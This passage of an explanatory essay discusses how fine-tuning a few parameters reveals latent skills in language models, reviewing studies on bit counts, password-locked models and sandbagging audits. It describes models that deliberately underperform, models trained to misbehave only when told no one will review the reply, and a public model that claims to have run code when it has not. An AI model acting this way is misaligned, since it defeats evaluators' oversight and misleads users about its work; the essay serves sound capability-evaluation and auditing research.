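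Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. If each parameter takes 16 bits, 100 of them can hold at most 1,600 bits, which is far too little to store much of what a model needs to answer arithmetic or science questions. The share of the gap recovered followed an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the number of trained parameters increased. This pattern held across tasks, model families and sizes, including reasoning models.

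"Up to half" is the best case, and the recovered part may not be a skill. Part of the gap may come from the format of the answers, as in the coding tests, and a few parameters may be enough to fix that. The number of parameters needed also depends on the task and the training goal. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) restricted the training of small image classifiers to a limited number of random directions. A classifier for 100 kinds of image needed more directions than one of nearly the same size for 10 kinds.

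*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) compares prompts and fine-tuning by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it can use the model. Such a program can contain a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or the parameters of an adapter. A program that contains training examples works much like Alice and Bob's procedure. It decompresses each batch with the current model, then trains the model on that batch before decompressing the next. The program's length includes everything except the model and standard software libraries.

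On GSM8K's math problems, none of the three pretrained models scored above 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. Prompts generally gave the best results at the shortest program lengths, training examples at medium lengths, and adapters at the longest. A version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with random parameters scored at most 1.1% with any of the methods, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained version, so the programs alone did not contain the skill.

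The last few points took far more information. The large Olmo 3 reached 78.4% with a program of about 1.2 million bits, some 275 times as many as for a score 6 points lower. The scores of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, stopped rising only at around 50 billion bits, or about 6 gigabytes. These lengths are upper limits, since shorter programs might exist. Still, they suggest that a model can have most of a skill ready while the rest requires much more training or a better search.

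After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the scores. Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this to mean that post-training makes existing abilities easy to reach. But the post-training data included GSM8K's training questions, so some of the effect may come from practice for that benchmark.

### Skills that researchers hid themselves

Researchers usually can't be certain whether a model had a skill before fine-tuning. They can get around this by hiding a skill on purpose. They train a model to do well on a task when the prompt contains a password and badly otherwise. An evaluator without the password then tries to recover the skill.

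*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to elicit the skill, even when they came from a narrow part of the skill's range. When no demonstrations were available, rewarding the model for good answers often worked too, but less reliably.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting and with steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations. It tested ordinary password-locked models and a more resistant kind made with circuit-breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's activations on chosen inputs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden skill in both kinds, while steering failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked for the more resistant models. Combining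 methods also helped, but the paper recommends fine-tuning wherever an evaluator can use it.

These results show that failure with prompts is weak evidence that a skill is missing. They are less informative about skills that nobody hid. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that deliberately underperform, also reports success with training. But it warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hold back because of goals that emerged in training or their own reasoning about the situation.

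Recovering a skill through fine-tuning also doesn't show whether the same training would have taught it to a model that never had it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested this for bad habits instead of skills, using matched controls. They trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave in one way, such as ignoring clear risks, but only when the system prompt indicated nobody would review the reply. Five controls behaved well in all cases. Ten kinds of prompt attack brought out the bad behavior about equally often in both groups.

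The team then fine-tuned all ten models on 450 open examples of the bad behavior but let only 5% of the parameters change. In every pair, the model with the hidden habit showed the behavior more strongly afterward than its control. The difference disappeared when too few parameters could change, because neither model learned anything. It shrank when too many could change, because the control also learned the behavior.

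Kane and colleagues found a similar difference in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a public model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Training 5% of an adapter's parameters brought out 64% as much of this behavior as training the whole adapter. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviors that never turned up in a large search of this model, the figure was zero. They have not measured how often the method gives a false alarm or misses a behavior the model already has. An auditor must also already have examples of the behavior.

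### Few bits, but whose skill?

A bit count depends on the training algorithm as well as the model. If model A from the first table were trained with a lower learning rate, each example would change it less. Its answers might then take 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 bits, the same as model B's, and its excess description length would double even though it knew no less beforehand. Donoway and colleagues consider this dependence desirable, since some training procedures extract information more efficiently than others. But counts from different models are comparable only if the training was the same, and even the same learning rate may suit one model better than another.

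The size of the estimate also depends on the coding method. Finzi and colleagues compared prequential coding with requential coding, a variant in which a trained teacher model guides the student. The prequential estimate was typically several times larger.

The count leaves out the contents of the questions and the training program, because Bob has both before Alice sends anything. An ordinary cross-entropy reduction leaves out the prompt in the same way. If each training question came with a full explanation of the method, the answers might take very few bits even though the model had just learned the method from the questions. A training program could also start by copying the parameters of a better model without adding to the count. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' count is stricter here, because their program has to include any training examples or prompt it uses.

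The bits also measure different things for prompts and fine-tuning. A prompt can score high just by containing the target text. Excess description length subtracts the model's loss on new questions, so giving away the training answers isn't enough to raise it. This makes it a better measure of learning that carries over to other questions, but it doesn't show how the model improved. A model that only learned to favor the most common answer, as BERT did with some optimized prompts, would also do better on new questions.

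A low count can mean that the model already answered well, that it had a hidden skill, or that the training failed, so the count needs to be read alongside the change in accuracy. A skill that matters only for rare questions also adds little to the count. If a rule saves 5 bits on 1% of the questions, learning it improves the average by only 0.05 bits per question, even if those are the questions an evaluator cares about most.

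Even a low bit count with a large gain in accuracy doesn't prove that the model had the whole skill before fine-tuning. For example, the task might be to add two numbers and then add 7 to the result. A model that can add may learn this from one or two examples, even though it couldn't have known the rule beforehand. Few bits are enough because it only has to learn the extra step. A researcher could find out how much the ability to add contributed by running the same training on a model that can't add.
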